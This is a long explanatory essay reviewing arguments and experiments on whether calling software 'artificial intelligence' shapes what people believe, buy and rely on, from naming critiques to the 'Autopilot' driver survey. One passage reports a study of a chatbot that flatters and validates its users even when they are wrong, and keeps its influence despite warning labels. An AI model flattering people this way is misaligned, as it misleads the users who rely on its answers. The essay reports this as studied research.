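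Theorem-proving systems are a small part of what people call AI, which also includes programs that prove no theorems, such as a bank's loan-scoring formula. The formula plainly lacks understanding, but whether the best language models also lack it depends on what the speaker means by "understanding". Anyone who says that AI does or doesn't understand therefore needs to specify which system they mean.

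### Is the name to blame?

Even if most people overestimate AI, the name may not be the reason. Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, cites 2021 research by the FrameWorks Institute. She sorts most of the misconceptions it found into two kinds: people don't know what AI is, and they assume it is smarter than they are. The researchers also found that people think of predictive algorithms as a kind of divination.

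That last finding is a problem for the argument against the name. People still imagined a crystal ball when the term was "predictive algorithm", a dry phrase that doesn't mention intelligence.

ELIZA raises the same problem. Weizenbaum named it after the heroine of *Pygmalion*, who learns to pass for a lady, so the name suggested a performance. Yet his secretary, who had only a typewriter and the program's replies, felt a strong urge to confide in it. Bender explains that the replies were enough because people make sense of a sentence by asking what its author must have been trying to convey, which means imagining a mind behind the words. They do this automatically, and it misleads them when a machine produces the words. She thinks chat windows and software that calls itself "I" make the problem worse. A company could keep both features even if it renamed its chatbot G0034.

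Films and advertisements could also account for people's beliefs. To measure the name's effect, researchers have to describe the same system under different names and compare what people think of it.

Bender's entry, like *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna, argues that "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies. Chatbots create an illusion of thought through language, and she blames the shared name for letting salespeople use that illusion to sell products that don't produce language, such as face-matching and loan-scoring software. A buyer impressed by ChatGPT can be misled this way without having a theory of what "intelligence" means.

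The borrowing argument, which Narayanan and Kapoor's "vehicle" comparison also supports, is probably the strongest case against the name. Bender weakens it by insisting that all these systems are separate and built for one purpose. That is true of a program that predicts protein shapes, but much less true of language models, since the same model can translate a letter, research a point of law and attempt a proof. "Con" is also too broad. It is a fair word for software that supposedly recognises criminals by their faces, one of Bender's examples, but a poor one for software whose proofs are correct.

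### The people behind the name

Some critics are more concerned that the name leaves out the people involved than that it exaggerates what the machine can do. Their main concern would remain even if the machines improved.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who has worked at Microsoft since 2006, thinks the name leaves out the people who wrote the text AI is built from. Lanier (2023), in *Oy, A.I.*, says that "there is no AI" and argues that what people call AI is a mystification that hides a new kind of social collaboration. In a New Yorker essay from the same year, quoted in Goforth's *Think of AI as a tool*, he likens GPT-4 to a version of Wikipedia with much more data, mashed together using statistics. When Florence Read of UnHerd asked whether his title meant that there was nothing to worry about, he said it didn't mean the technology was safe.

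For Bender and Hanna, the missing people include the workers who label data and rate answers, usually for low pay. "AI is always people," they write. Tucker is more concerned with companies and governments. In her view, a sentence such as "AI decides who gets benefits" leaves out everyone who bought, built or approved the software.

Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued in his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* that the name made people concentrate on imitating humans, when many of the urgent problems were about building large systems that use data soundly. His example was an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy, which showed white spots that doctors treated as a sign of Down syndrome. Jordan found that the statistics behind this came from an older, lower-resolution machine, and he suspected that the newer machine was just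 showing more specks. An artificial doctor trained on the same statistics would have made the same mistake.

### What else could people call it?

Willison defended the term "artificial intelligence" in January 2024 and later that year gave a conference talk about what language models are good for. Pam (2024) passed on a report of the talk, *Imitation, not artificial, intelligence*, whose headline suggests the name "imitation intelligence". Jordan preferred "intelligence augmentation" for software that helps people think, such as a search engine. Bender and colleagues had already called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. Each of these names would also cause some confusion.

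| Name | Who suggested or adopted it | What it could mislead people about |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model | Krycho | It leaves out loan-scoring and face-matching software, and "language" gives no hint of mathematics. |
| Machine training, for "machine learning" | Tucker | It sounds as if a person teaches the system each thing it can do. |
| Imitation intelligence | Willison's talk, in Pam | It sounds as if the system can only copy, which is wrong for a new proof. |
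| Social collaboration | Lanier, in Goforth | It sounds as if the people who wrote the training text agreed to take part. |
| Intelligence augmentation | Jordan | It sounds as if a person is in charge, even when software rejects loan applicants unaided. |
| Stochastic parrot | Bender and colleagues | It sounds as if the output is only repetition. |
| Super Intelligence | The US government | It sounds as if a spam filter is cleverer than its user. |

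"Next-word predictor" fairly describes how a language model produces text, but it gives almost no idea of what the model can do. Supporters of names that describe a mechanism tend to overlook this problem. Calling a brain a network of cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals is accurate but uninformative in the same way. People may trust a system they shouldn't because of its grand name, but a modest name can also mislead them into dismissing a system that deserves their attention.

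People may not adopt a new name for AI. Linehan (2026), in *Donald Trump's rebranding of AI is doomed from the start*, thinks that rebranding campaigns never change how people choose to speak.

Tucker's solution doesn't need everyone's agreement. In March 2022 her center stopped using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work and replaced them with explanations. Its writers try to be specific about what a technology is and how it works. They name the company that makes it and attribute actions to people rather than to software. Instead of writing that states use AI to check the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits, Tucker would write that states have hired a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching software.

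These explanations take more words, and the writer has to find out how the system works first. Sometimes the writer can't, because the companies that sell the system treat its method as a trade secret, as with software that supposedly reads workers' emotions from pictures of them. Tucker's rule in that case is to tell readers that the company won't explain how the software works.

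## Do people judge the same system differently when it is called AI?

To test whether the name "AI" affects what people think of a piece of software, a researcher can give each participant one of several descriptions that are identical except for the name. For example, one person reads that "an artificial intelligence" scores a call centre's staff, and another reads that "an algorithm" does.

The researcher has to hand out the copies at random, because people who choose to read about AI may be younger or fonder of gadgets than people who choose to read about statistics. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly across the groups. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the name must be the reason, because nothing else in the text changed.

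Studies that don't assign the names at random can easily mislead. Chacon (2024) compared a year of Twitter posts that used different terms. Positive posts outnumbered negative ones by 42 percentage points for "artificial intelligence", 15 for "algorithm" and 6 for "chatbot". He concluded that more human-sounding names could make people accept algorithms more readily. But the posts came from different people writing about different things, and someone who tweets about "the algorithm" is quite likely complaining about a social media feed. In experiments that assign the names at random, "artificial intelligence" sometimes does worse than "algorithm".

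### Ten names and no description

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) is one of the most thorough comparisons of names for such systems. In its first experiment, 397 people, most of them in the UK, each saw one of ten names. They rated their agreement with statements about the thing named, such as that it "has intentions" or is "controllable by humans". The statements covered six properties: how easy it was to picture, and how familiar, complex, controllable, human-like and competent it seemed.

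The table gives the average ratings for four of these properties, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Name | Complex | Controllable | Human-like | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Machine learning | 3.79 | 3.38 | 2.09 | 3.69 |
| Algorithm | 3.66 | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Robot | 3.82 | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.68 | 3.43 | 1.93 | 3.44 |
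| Decision support system | 3.24 | 3.37 | 2.33 | 3.45 |
| Automated system | 3.19 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 3.71 |
| Technical system | 3.60 | 3.78 | 1.74 | 3.88 |
| Computer program | 3.51 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Computer | 3.25 | 4.22 | 1.65 | 4.23 |

"Artificial intelligence" got the highest rating for human-likeness, as critics of the name would expect, but its rating of 2.39 was below the middle of the scale. On average, people disagreed that an artificial intelligence has beliefs, desires or free will, though less firmly than people who saw "computer program".

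The competence ratings support the critics' argument less well. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more capable than "statistical model" or "algorithm", but no more capable than "computer program" or "computer". A company may therefore make its product sound more powerful by calling it AI instead of a statistical model, but it would probably gain nothing if it had been calling the product a computer program.

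These ratings have a basic weakness because participants read no description of any system. A person who sees "computer" probably thinks of the one on their desk, which is more familiar and easier to control than most things people call AI. The names accounted for 44 percent of the variation in familiarity ratings, the most for any property, but much of that may reflect real differences between the things people had in mind.

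The same participants also compared their system with a human at thirteen tasks, including forecasting the weather, reading X-rays, evaluating job interviews and diagnosing mental illness. The names made no significant difference, and the largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other name was 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Ratings varied far more by task, with diagnosing mental illness scoring 1.73 points below identifying faces. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led people to treat every name as "not a human". People who saw "artificial intelligence" found the system more human-like than people who saw most of the other names did, but they didn't expect it to do these tasks any better.

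### One worker, seven judges

The second experiment kept the situation fixed. Langer and colleagues gave 622 people, again mostly in the UK, a short story about a worker called Chris, taken from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee. In one version, Chris works in a factory, and a system sends him to check a machine part based on records of how often such parts break. In the other, he works in a call centre, and a system evaluates his performance from the content and tone of his calls. In both versions, the system decides without human intervention.

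Each participant read one version, in which the system had one of six names or was replaced by "a manager". They then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was to Chris and how much they trusted it to be a good decision.

| Who decides | Fairness, call centre | Trust, call centre | Fairness, factory | Trust, factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
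| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |

In the call centre, "artificial intelligence" was rated lowest for both fairness and trust. People rated "algorithm" and "statistical model" significantly fairer, and trusted those two and "robot" significantly more. "Computer program" and "automated system" did not differ reliably from "artificial intelligence". In the factory, fairness ratings hardly differed between names. Of the names for the machine, "statistical model" was rated highest in the call centre but lowest in the factory, so no name is best in every setting.

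Participants also answered seven questions about whether the procedure was just, such as whether Chris had been able to appeal. The names made no difference to these answers. Langer and colleagues suggest that averaging seven answers may have hidden an effect. Several of the questions may also have had little to do with the name, since whether a worker can appeal doesn't depend on what his employer calls the software.

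In the call centre, "AI" was the name people trusted least, although critics of the name usually worry that it makes people trust software too much. The choice of name mattered less than whether a machine or a human was doing the judging. Even "statistical model" scored 1.75 points below the human manager for fairness.

### How big is that difference?

A gap of one point on a seven-point scale is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's ratings vary. It is large if nearly everyone in a group gives the same rating, but less impressive if ratings within every group run from 1 to 7. Researchers therefore divide the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around the average. The result is called the standardised difference, or *d*. By a common rule of thumb, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

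For fairness in the call centre, the 40 people who read "artificial intelligence" gave an average of 3.00 with a standard deviation of 1.45. The 42 who read "sophisticated statistical model" gave 4.05 with a standard deviation of 1.64. Combining the two standard deviations gives about 1.55, so:

d = (4.05 − 3.00) / 1.55 ≈ 0.68

This is a fairly large effect for a change of a few words, though the two groups' ratings still overlap a great deal. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had read "statistical model" would give the higher rating about 68 times in 100, compared with 50 if the wording had no effect. This assumes the ratings roughly follow a bell curve.

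The name moved the average opinion from "rather unfair" to about the middle of the scale. An employer that renamed its call-scoring software might face fewer objections, but would not have convinced the staff that the software is fair.

The figure of 0.68 is also imprecise and probably too high. The groups were small, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. The figure also compares the highest-rated and lowest-rated of six names, and the widest gap in a set is usually wide partly by chance. The same calculation for "artificial intelligence" against "computer program" gives only about 0.1. In the factory, "artificial intelligence" and "statistical model" were rated almost equally fair, and "artificial intelligence" was rated about 0.3 higher on trust.

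Experiments with small groups can also miss real differences. With about 40 people per name, an experiment has a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. Langer and colleagues found no significant difference between "artificial intelligence" and "computer program", but they could easily have missed a modest one.

### Are some names simply nicer?

Ragot, Martin and Michaud–Redon (2020), in *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, collected words related to AI in a preliminary study of 705 people, then tested the effect of such words on anxiety in an experiment with 552 people. The wording made a difference, and people viewed computers more favourably than robots or "new technologies". The researchers published only a short abstract without effect sizes, so it is hard to say whether the difference was large enough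 to matter.

*Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?* (Shank, Burns and colleagues, 2020) asked 66 people in the US to rate 25 technology names. They rated the names from −4 to +4 on three scales that psychologists use to describe the emotional meaning of words: good or bad, powerful or weak, and active or inactive. The study dropped seven participants who rated almost everything as neutral.

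People rated "a laptop" highest for goodness, at 2.11. "A software program" got 1.46, "an artificial intelligence" 1.13 and "a bot" −0.38, the only negative goodness score in the set. Shank and colleagues point out that people use the last three terms for the same chat software. "An artificial intelligence" was rated less good than "a software program" but nearly twice as powerful, at 1.41 against 0.76. People also tended to like the terms they heard more often.

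Each participant in this study rated all 25 names, so participants were not randomly assigned to different names. Seeing the names in a row probably led people to look for distinctions between them, which may have exaggerated the differences in ratings. Outside a survey, most people see one name at a time. Still, the pattern helps to explain why the name "AI" can make software sound both impressive and unwelcome.

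### What do people think the words cover?

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,000 US adults that included two wording experiments.

One survey asked people whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", with the term chosen at random, require careful management. About 82 percent agreed overall, and the wording made no significant difference. That isn't very surprising, since few people would oppose managing robots carefully, and such broad agreement leaves little room for a change of name to show an effect.

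In the other experiment, Zhang and Dafoe randomly gave each person one of four terms: "artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". Without defining the term, they asked which of ten products used it. All ten used AI or machine learning. Of the people given "artificial intelligence", 63 percent picked virtual assistants and 56 percent picked driverless cars, but Google Search, Google Translate and Netflix recommendations were each picked by fewer than half.

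According to the survey's appendix, the term made a significant difference for every one of the ten products except social robots. After allowing for how long people spent on the survey, people given the term "automation" picked about one more product than those given "artificial intelligence". Only 68 percent of the "robotics" group picked industrial robots, so some of the answers were probably careless.

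Zhang and Dafoe found that people take the four words to cover different things, so a poll about "AI" and a poll about "automation" may get different answers because the respondents have different machines in mind. The "AI" group might have thought of a talking assistant but not of the translation software they use. This effect differs from the one in the call centre because Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask whether the products were any good.

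### Do people follow an "algorithm" more than a "chatbot"?

Most of these experiments measure opinions. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026) also measured whether people took the advice. The researchers preregistered both of their studies, recording their plans before collecting the data.

In the first, 115 people said whose advice they would prefer, with a human and several names for AI systems among the options. One task was predicting stock prices, which has a right answer, and the other was measuring romantic attraction, which is more a matter of opinion. In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to a name and a task. They measured the effect of the advice with a standard formula:

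weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

For example, someone guesses that a share will cost $100, reads advice that it will cost $140, and changes the guess to $120. The weight is 20/40, or 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it completely gives a weight of 1.

For both tasks, people preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed its advice more closely. If the advice is equally good under both names, at least one group is relying on it too much or too little, but the experiment can't show which.

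People may also have been responding sensibly to the name. "Chatbot" suggests software for conversation, and a person might reasonably doubt that such software is good at predicting share prices. A name can indicate what a system is for, so participants who know nothing else about the system have good reason to take it into account.

### Changing the description as well as the name

Related experiments keep the word "AI" and change the language around it. If "intelligence" misleads people by making software sound human, phrases such as "the system thinks" should too.

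In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this on 954 people. The team included Emily Bender, one of the best-known critics of the name "artificial intelligence". They invented eight pairs of products, including two legal advice systems and two tutoring apps. In each pair, one product had a human-like description, with verbs such as "know" or "decide", and the other had a plain one. The researchers randomly assigned the descriptions within each pair. Participants chose the product they would trust more, or the one they thought would give its users better output.

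Overall, people were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description. The combination of product type and particular kinds of human-like language seemed to matter more than human-like language alone. This result is more convincing because Bender and her colleagues had good reason to hope for a different one.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test of this kind between January and May 2026, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They analysed answers from 815 people in the US, most of whom read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems such as Netflix's. Half of these readers got a version that described the systems in human terms, saying for instance that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do". The other half got a plain version that referred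 to "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors. Hou and colleagues then used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. For twelve of the thirteen outcomes, "no difference between the versions" fitted the data better than "some difference". The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

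A null result like this could just mean that one reading session is too short to change anyone's mind. To check, the researchers gave another 97 people articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Those readers became clearly less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. So a single session can change people's views, but removing the human-like phrases while keeping the content made little difference.

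Hou and colleagues had about 360 people on each side, so they could have detected effects of roughly 0.2, much smaller than the one in Langer's call centre. They acknowledge that their experiment does not rule out a slow effect from years of exposure. The experiment also doesn't directly test the effect of the name, because every group answered questions about "AI".

Changing the adjective in front of "AI" seems to have a limited effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The choice of word did not significantly change how people judged three specific scenarios, but those who read "trustworthy" thought the technology would be easier to use and attributed more goodwill to it.

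### Why do the results differ?

Langer and colleagues think the task is one reason, since names matter more where people already dislike the idea of a machine deciding. Someone uneasy about software judging Chris's tone of voice looks for clues about what the software is, and the name is the only clue in the story. Hardly anyone worries about software sending Chris to check a machine part, so readers don't think much about the name. They offer this explanation tentatively, but it fits their data well.

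The amount of other information probably matters even more. Participants in Langer's first experiment were given only a name, those in the second got a few sentences, and Hou's participants got several pages. Langer and colleagues expect a name to have less effect if people also learn, for example, that the system's predictions are right 95 percent of the time.

People who have seen a system work can judge it by more than its name. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a 2026 experiment with 2,610 people, found that a basic notice that the system was AI did not change how people rated it after a live chat. This suggests that names most influence opinions of software people never get to try, such as programs that score loan applicants or evaluate staff. Separate experiments have tested how an AI label affects what people buy and use.

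Differences between countries could also explain some of the variation. Langer's participants were mostly from the UK and Hou's all lived in the US, but the two teams also used different wording and asked different questions, so their results can't show how much the country matters. A translated name may also have different associations.

Some of this evidence also predates the widespread use of chatbots. Langer and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Their participants rated "artificial intelligence" as less familiar than "algorithm", which would be surprising today. In April 2023, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues could still run an experiment on first encounters with chatbots because many people had little or no experience of them.

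Opinions have changed since then. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, studied the metaphors people use for AI and found that it had rapidly come to seem warmer and more human-like to them. A person who read "artificial intelligence" in a story about a call centre may have pictured something from a film in 2021, but would probably picture a chatbot in 2026, perhaps one they had used recently.

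### Has anyone repeated the older experiments?

Nobody appears to have repeated the name comparisons by Langer, Ragot, Shank, or Zhang and Dafoe since 2023. More recently, Chacon and colleagues found that a name can affect behaviour as well as opinion. But they report on "algorithm" and "chatbot", so their result doesn't show whether people still think "artificial intelligence" judges a person less fairly than a "statistical model" does. None of these experiments tested "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI.

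Inie and Hou changed the descriptions but kept the term "AI", so their null results are not failed replications. The main reason to expect the word "intelligence" to have a large immediate effect on opinion was the idea that human-sounding language has one, and these results make that idea less likely.

A repeat large enough to detect a difference of 0.2 would cost only about £540 before fees. This assumes 400 people for "artificial intelligence" and 400 for "statistical model", each paid the 67 pence that Langer and colleagues paid participants in the Chris experiment for about four minutes' work.

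## Does the AI label change what people buy, use and rely on?

Most of the experiments that compared names for AI measured opinions, such as whether a call centre's software had judged a worker fairly. Opinions are an imperfect guide to behaviour. Someone can say in a survey that they distrust AI and still use a translation app because it is free and works. To get closer to behaviour, many researchers ask about intentions, such as how likely people are to buy a certain television. Intentions can mislead too, because turning down a hypothetical television has no consequences.

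### Does "AI" put buyers off?

The best-known experiments on this question suggest that the AI label makes people less willing to buy a product. Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu ran six experiments with more than 1,000 US adults. In one, described in Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024), two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that only one included the term "artificial intelligence". The group that saw the term said they were less likely to buy the television. The researchers got the same result in all eight categories of products and services they tested.

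The researchers think the term lowers emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people feel relying on a product, and that lower trust makes people less willing to buy. The first step has better support than the second because they randomly assigned the wording but couldn't randomly assign trust. Someone who suspected that the AI television would be hard to set up might have reported less trust and less interest in buying it, without one causing the other.

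The term put people off more when they considered the product risky, as with medical devices, financial services and expensive electronics. That makes sense, because a bad medical device can do much more harm than a bad film recommendation.

The researchers' point of comparison for "AI" isn't entirely clear. The university describes a version with the term and a version without it, but Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that the alternative to "AI-powered" was "high tech". If so, some of the gap may come from the appeal of "high tech", and a company that deleted "AI" from the box without replacing it might gain less than the results suggest.

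Later experiments on related questions mostly don't show the same aversion. *Creative destruction* (2026), a study of an experimental market for games, comes closest to real buying. Amateur and professional designers competed with an AI, and the researchers measured how much consumers would pay for each game. Telling consumers who designed a game did not change what they would pay, and they preferred the AI's games even when they knew. Telling them that the human designer would receive the amount they named also made no difference.

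In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 396 people read about companies that used either an AI or a person to make sure they met moral standards. Average intention to buy was higher with the AI, at 5.14 versus 4.64 for one kind of product and 4.86 versus 4.48 for a morally riskier kind. Because the experiment compared an AI with a human, it doesn't show the effect of adding the word "AI" to an otherwise unchanged product.

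Cicek advises marketers to describe what a product does and leave out the AI buzzwords. Going further and falsely denying the use of AI could put buyers off. *AI-washing* (2025) reports an experiment in which about 400 people learned both what a company said about its use of AI and what it really did. Intention to buy averaged 3.06 for a company that truthfully said it used no AI, and 1.95 for one that said so falsely. Falsely boasting about AI had no significant negative effect.

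The findings from the game market and the television experiments may be compatible, since names seem to matter less once people can judge a product for themselves. Games are also low-risk purchases, for which Cicek and his colleagues would expect the label to have a smaller effect. None of these studies contains sales figures, so they can't show how much the word "AI" has raised or lowered television sales.

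### Do people perform better when they think an AI is helping?

A patient who takes a sugar pill may feel better because they expect it to work, which doctors call a placebo effect. Several research teams have tested for the same effect with AI by telling people that an AI is helping them, providing no AI, and measuring what changes.

In an early study, *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles online. Some believed that an AI was analyzing their webcam image to choose puzzles of suitable difficulty. They rated their own performance higher than people who expected no help rated theirs, but their error rate was not significantly different.

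In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) used a more elaborate story. Participants wore a cap of electrodes while playing a card game. The researchers told them that an AI was reading their brain activity and adjusting inaudible sounds to sharpen their minds, but played no sounds. Each player turned over cards from a set of 27. Most cards won a few points, but a bad one lost 250 or 750, so turning over more cards meant taking more risk.

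The 27 people in the analysis expected to score 480 points with the AI's help and 347 without it. Their actual scores can't show whether they played better, because the researchers had rigged the game. The team wanted to measure risk-taking, and telling people they had the AI's help had no clear direct effect on how many cards they turned over. Those who expected the most help did take more risks when they thought they had it. But the researchers didn't assign these expectations, so people with high expectations may have differed from the others in other ways. Aalto University publicised the study under a headline saying that blind trust in such technology "encourages risk taking even if the tech is a sham", which is a stronger claim than the result supports.

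Afterwards, players in the study by Villa and colleagues were closer to undecided than convinced that the system had improved their performance. Their agreement averaged 4.11 on a scale from 1 to 7, where the midpoint is 4. The researchers counted 3 as neutral and reported that players still believed in the system.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, measured how well people performed on a letter-recognition task. A letter flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, and participants pressed a key to show which of two letters it had been. They did this 200 times with a supposed AI adjusting the task to their stress levels and 200 times with it supposedly off.

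| | "AI" on | "AI" off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 200, by participants' own estimate | 142 | 130 |
| Correct answers, measured | 90.07% | 89.35% |
| Time to answer, measured | 604 ms | 611 ms |

The estimates are averages of what 64 people said before and after the task. Participants credited the AI with about 12 extra correct answers, but the measured difference was between one and two. They were 7 milliseconds faster when they thought AI was helping and 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first, so practice sped them up about three times as much as the imaginary AI.

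Even this small gain may not be a placebo effect. When the researchers revealed the trick, 10 people said they had never believed in the AI and 27 said they had been suspicious. Yet the gain in speed did not depend on what people said they had believed. If belief caused the improvement, the doubters should have improved less, though some of them may have claimed to be doubters only because they didn't want to admit they had been fooled.

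Kloft and colleagues also tried to lower expectations by telling about half the participants that the system was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse. Those participants still expected it to help them. Careless reading seems to be part of the reason. In an online follow-up with 90 people, everyone read the negative description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. That half no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI, though they still expected to be faster.

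The most recent of these experiments used a computer mouse, a product that companies sell as "AI-assisted". In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students each click 675 times on targets of different sizes and distances. The students used the same ordinary office mouse throughout. For a third of the clicks, they believed that an AI was predicting and smoothing their movements, and for another third, that it was also reading signals from a sensor under their left hand. The researchers staged a small setup error to make the story convincing.

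The students expected to do better with both kinds of AI, but their speed and accuracy stayed the same, and they didn't find the task any easier or the mouse more usable. With 28 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a medium-sized effect. It would probably have missed a gain as small as the one Kloft and colleagues found, so the two results don't conflict. von Felten and colleagues mention other work in which a fake AI did improve speed or reaction time, so the evidence on performance is mixed. But expectations have risen much more, and more consistently, than performance has.

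### Why might a modest description win more cooperation?

High expectations can also make people harder to please. Psychologists call one version of this idea contrast theory. In its simplest form:

satisfaction = performance − expectation

Suppose a travel chatbot handles 7 out of 10 requests correctly, and customers' satisfaction is the number it handles correctly minus the number they expected. If the company calls the chatbot a trainee, customers expect 4, so their satisfaction is +3. If the company calls it an expert, they expect 9, so their satisfaction is −2. When the chatbot misunderstands a request, customers who were told it was a trainee are more likely to rephrase it, while those who were told it was an expert may give up.

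Assimilation theory predicts the opposite, that people's judgment moves towards their expectation because they see what they expect to see. If it moves halfway, customers who expected 4 will rate the chatbot 5.5, and customers who expected 9 will rate it 8. On this theory, the company should call the chatbot an expert.

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tested the two theories against each other in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. People in the US planned a holiday by typing messages to what they thought was an AI, but the replies came from trained customer-support workers. Some participants had read that the AI was modelled on a toddler or an inexperienced teenager, others that it was modelled on a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional, and the rest had read no comparison. The workers didn't know which description each participant had seen.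 The analysis covered 140 people, and all ratings in the table run from 1 to 5.

| | Toddler or teenager | Executive or professional |
|---|---|---|
| Usability expected beforehand | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after the conversation | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

The results for competence supported contrast theory, as the modest descriptions led to higher ratings for the same service. On average, even people who read the grander descriptions rated the service above what they had expected, but by about 0.5 points, compared with 1.6 for those who read the modest ones.

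The results for warmth fit assimilation theory better. People were more willing to cooperate with an "AI" whose description sounded friendly, and they wrote more to it, an average of 101 words against 82. This was one of the few differences in what participants did, and the researchers found no other significant differences in the language of the conversations. Participants reported whether they were willing to keep using the service, but nobody checked whether they came back.

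Performance must also matter on its own, not just relative to expectations. Under the simple formula, a terrible chatbot that scores 2 when people expect 0 would be better than a good one that scores 9 when people expect 8. Lowering expectations also didn't always help. In a second experiment, with about 20 people per description, the "toddler" description did much better than "young student", "recent graduate" and "trained professional", but those three did about equally well.

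Modest descriptions can also lose users, because people have to try a product before it can exceed their expectations. Khadpe and colleagues asked another 80 people how interested they were in trying the service, without letting them use it. Interest averaged 2.95 when the service was described as competent and 1.5 when it was described as incompetent. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people try a service described as a "trainee" and 80 percent of them stay, while 60 out of 100 try one described as an "expert" and half stay. The "trainee" would have 16 users and the "expert" 30. The researchers suggest describing the service as competent to attract people, then lowering their expectations once the conversation starts.

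All the participants thought they were using an AI, so these experiments test the effect of what a company promises, and the name "AI" is only one part of that. It may not be a large part, since Langer's participants thought "artificial intelligence" sounded no more competent than "computer program". Promising little also helps only if the product is good. The "toddler" in this study exceeded expectations because it was an adult with experience in customer support, and a chatbot that performed like a toddler would only have met them.

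### Do labels change whose advice people follow?

An AI label can change what people think of a system without changing how much they follow its advice. Von Felten and colleagues describe an experiment in which Leffrang and Mueller found this by labelling an ordinary statistical model "AI". *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) similarly found that labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive to readers.

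A plain warning doesn't necessarily help either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, everyone talked to the same chatbot, which tended to flatter its users. Some people saw a banner above the chat saying it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". Warnings changed how people saw the chatbot but didn't reduce its influence on them.

The experiment by Chacon and colleagues is an exception. Participants followed advice more closely when the adviser was called an "algorithm" than when it was called a "chatbot", perhaps because the name was all they knew about it.

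### What did drivers think "Autopilot" allowed?

Relying too much on a system's name is most dangerous in a car. Many new cars have Level 2 automation, which means they can steer within a lane and control their speed at the same time, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. Tesla called its Level 2 system Autopilot.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, tested whether such names mislead people. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports its 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers gave each driver two of five real system names, chosen at random, without the makers' names or any other information, and asked what would be safe to do while each system was on.

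IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48 percent of people asked about the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. The figure was 33 percent or lower for each of the other names: Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3 percent for the others. About 800 people judged each name, so the 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

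Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers who took their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check where they were looking. Yet more drivers thought they could let go with Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel, than with Super Cruise.

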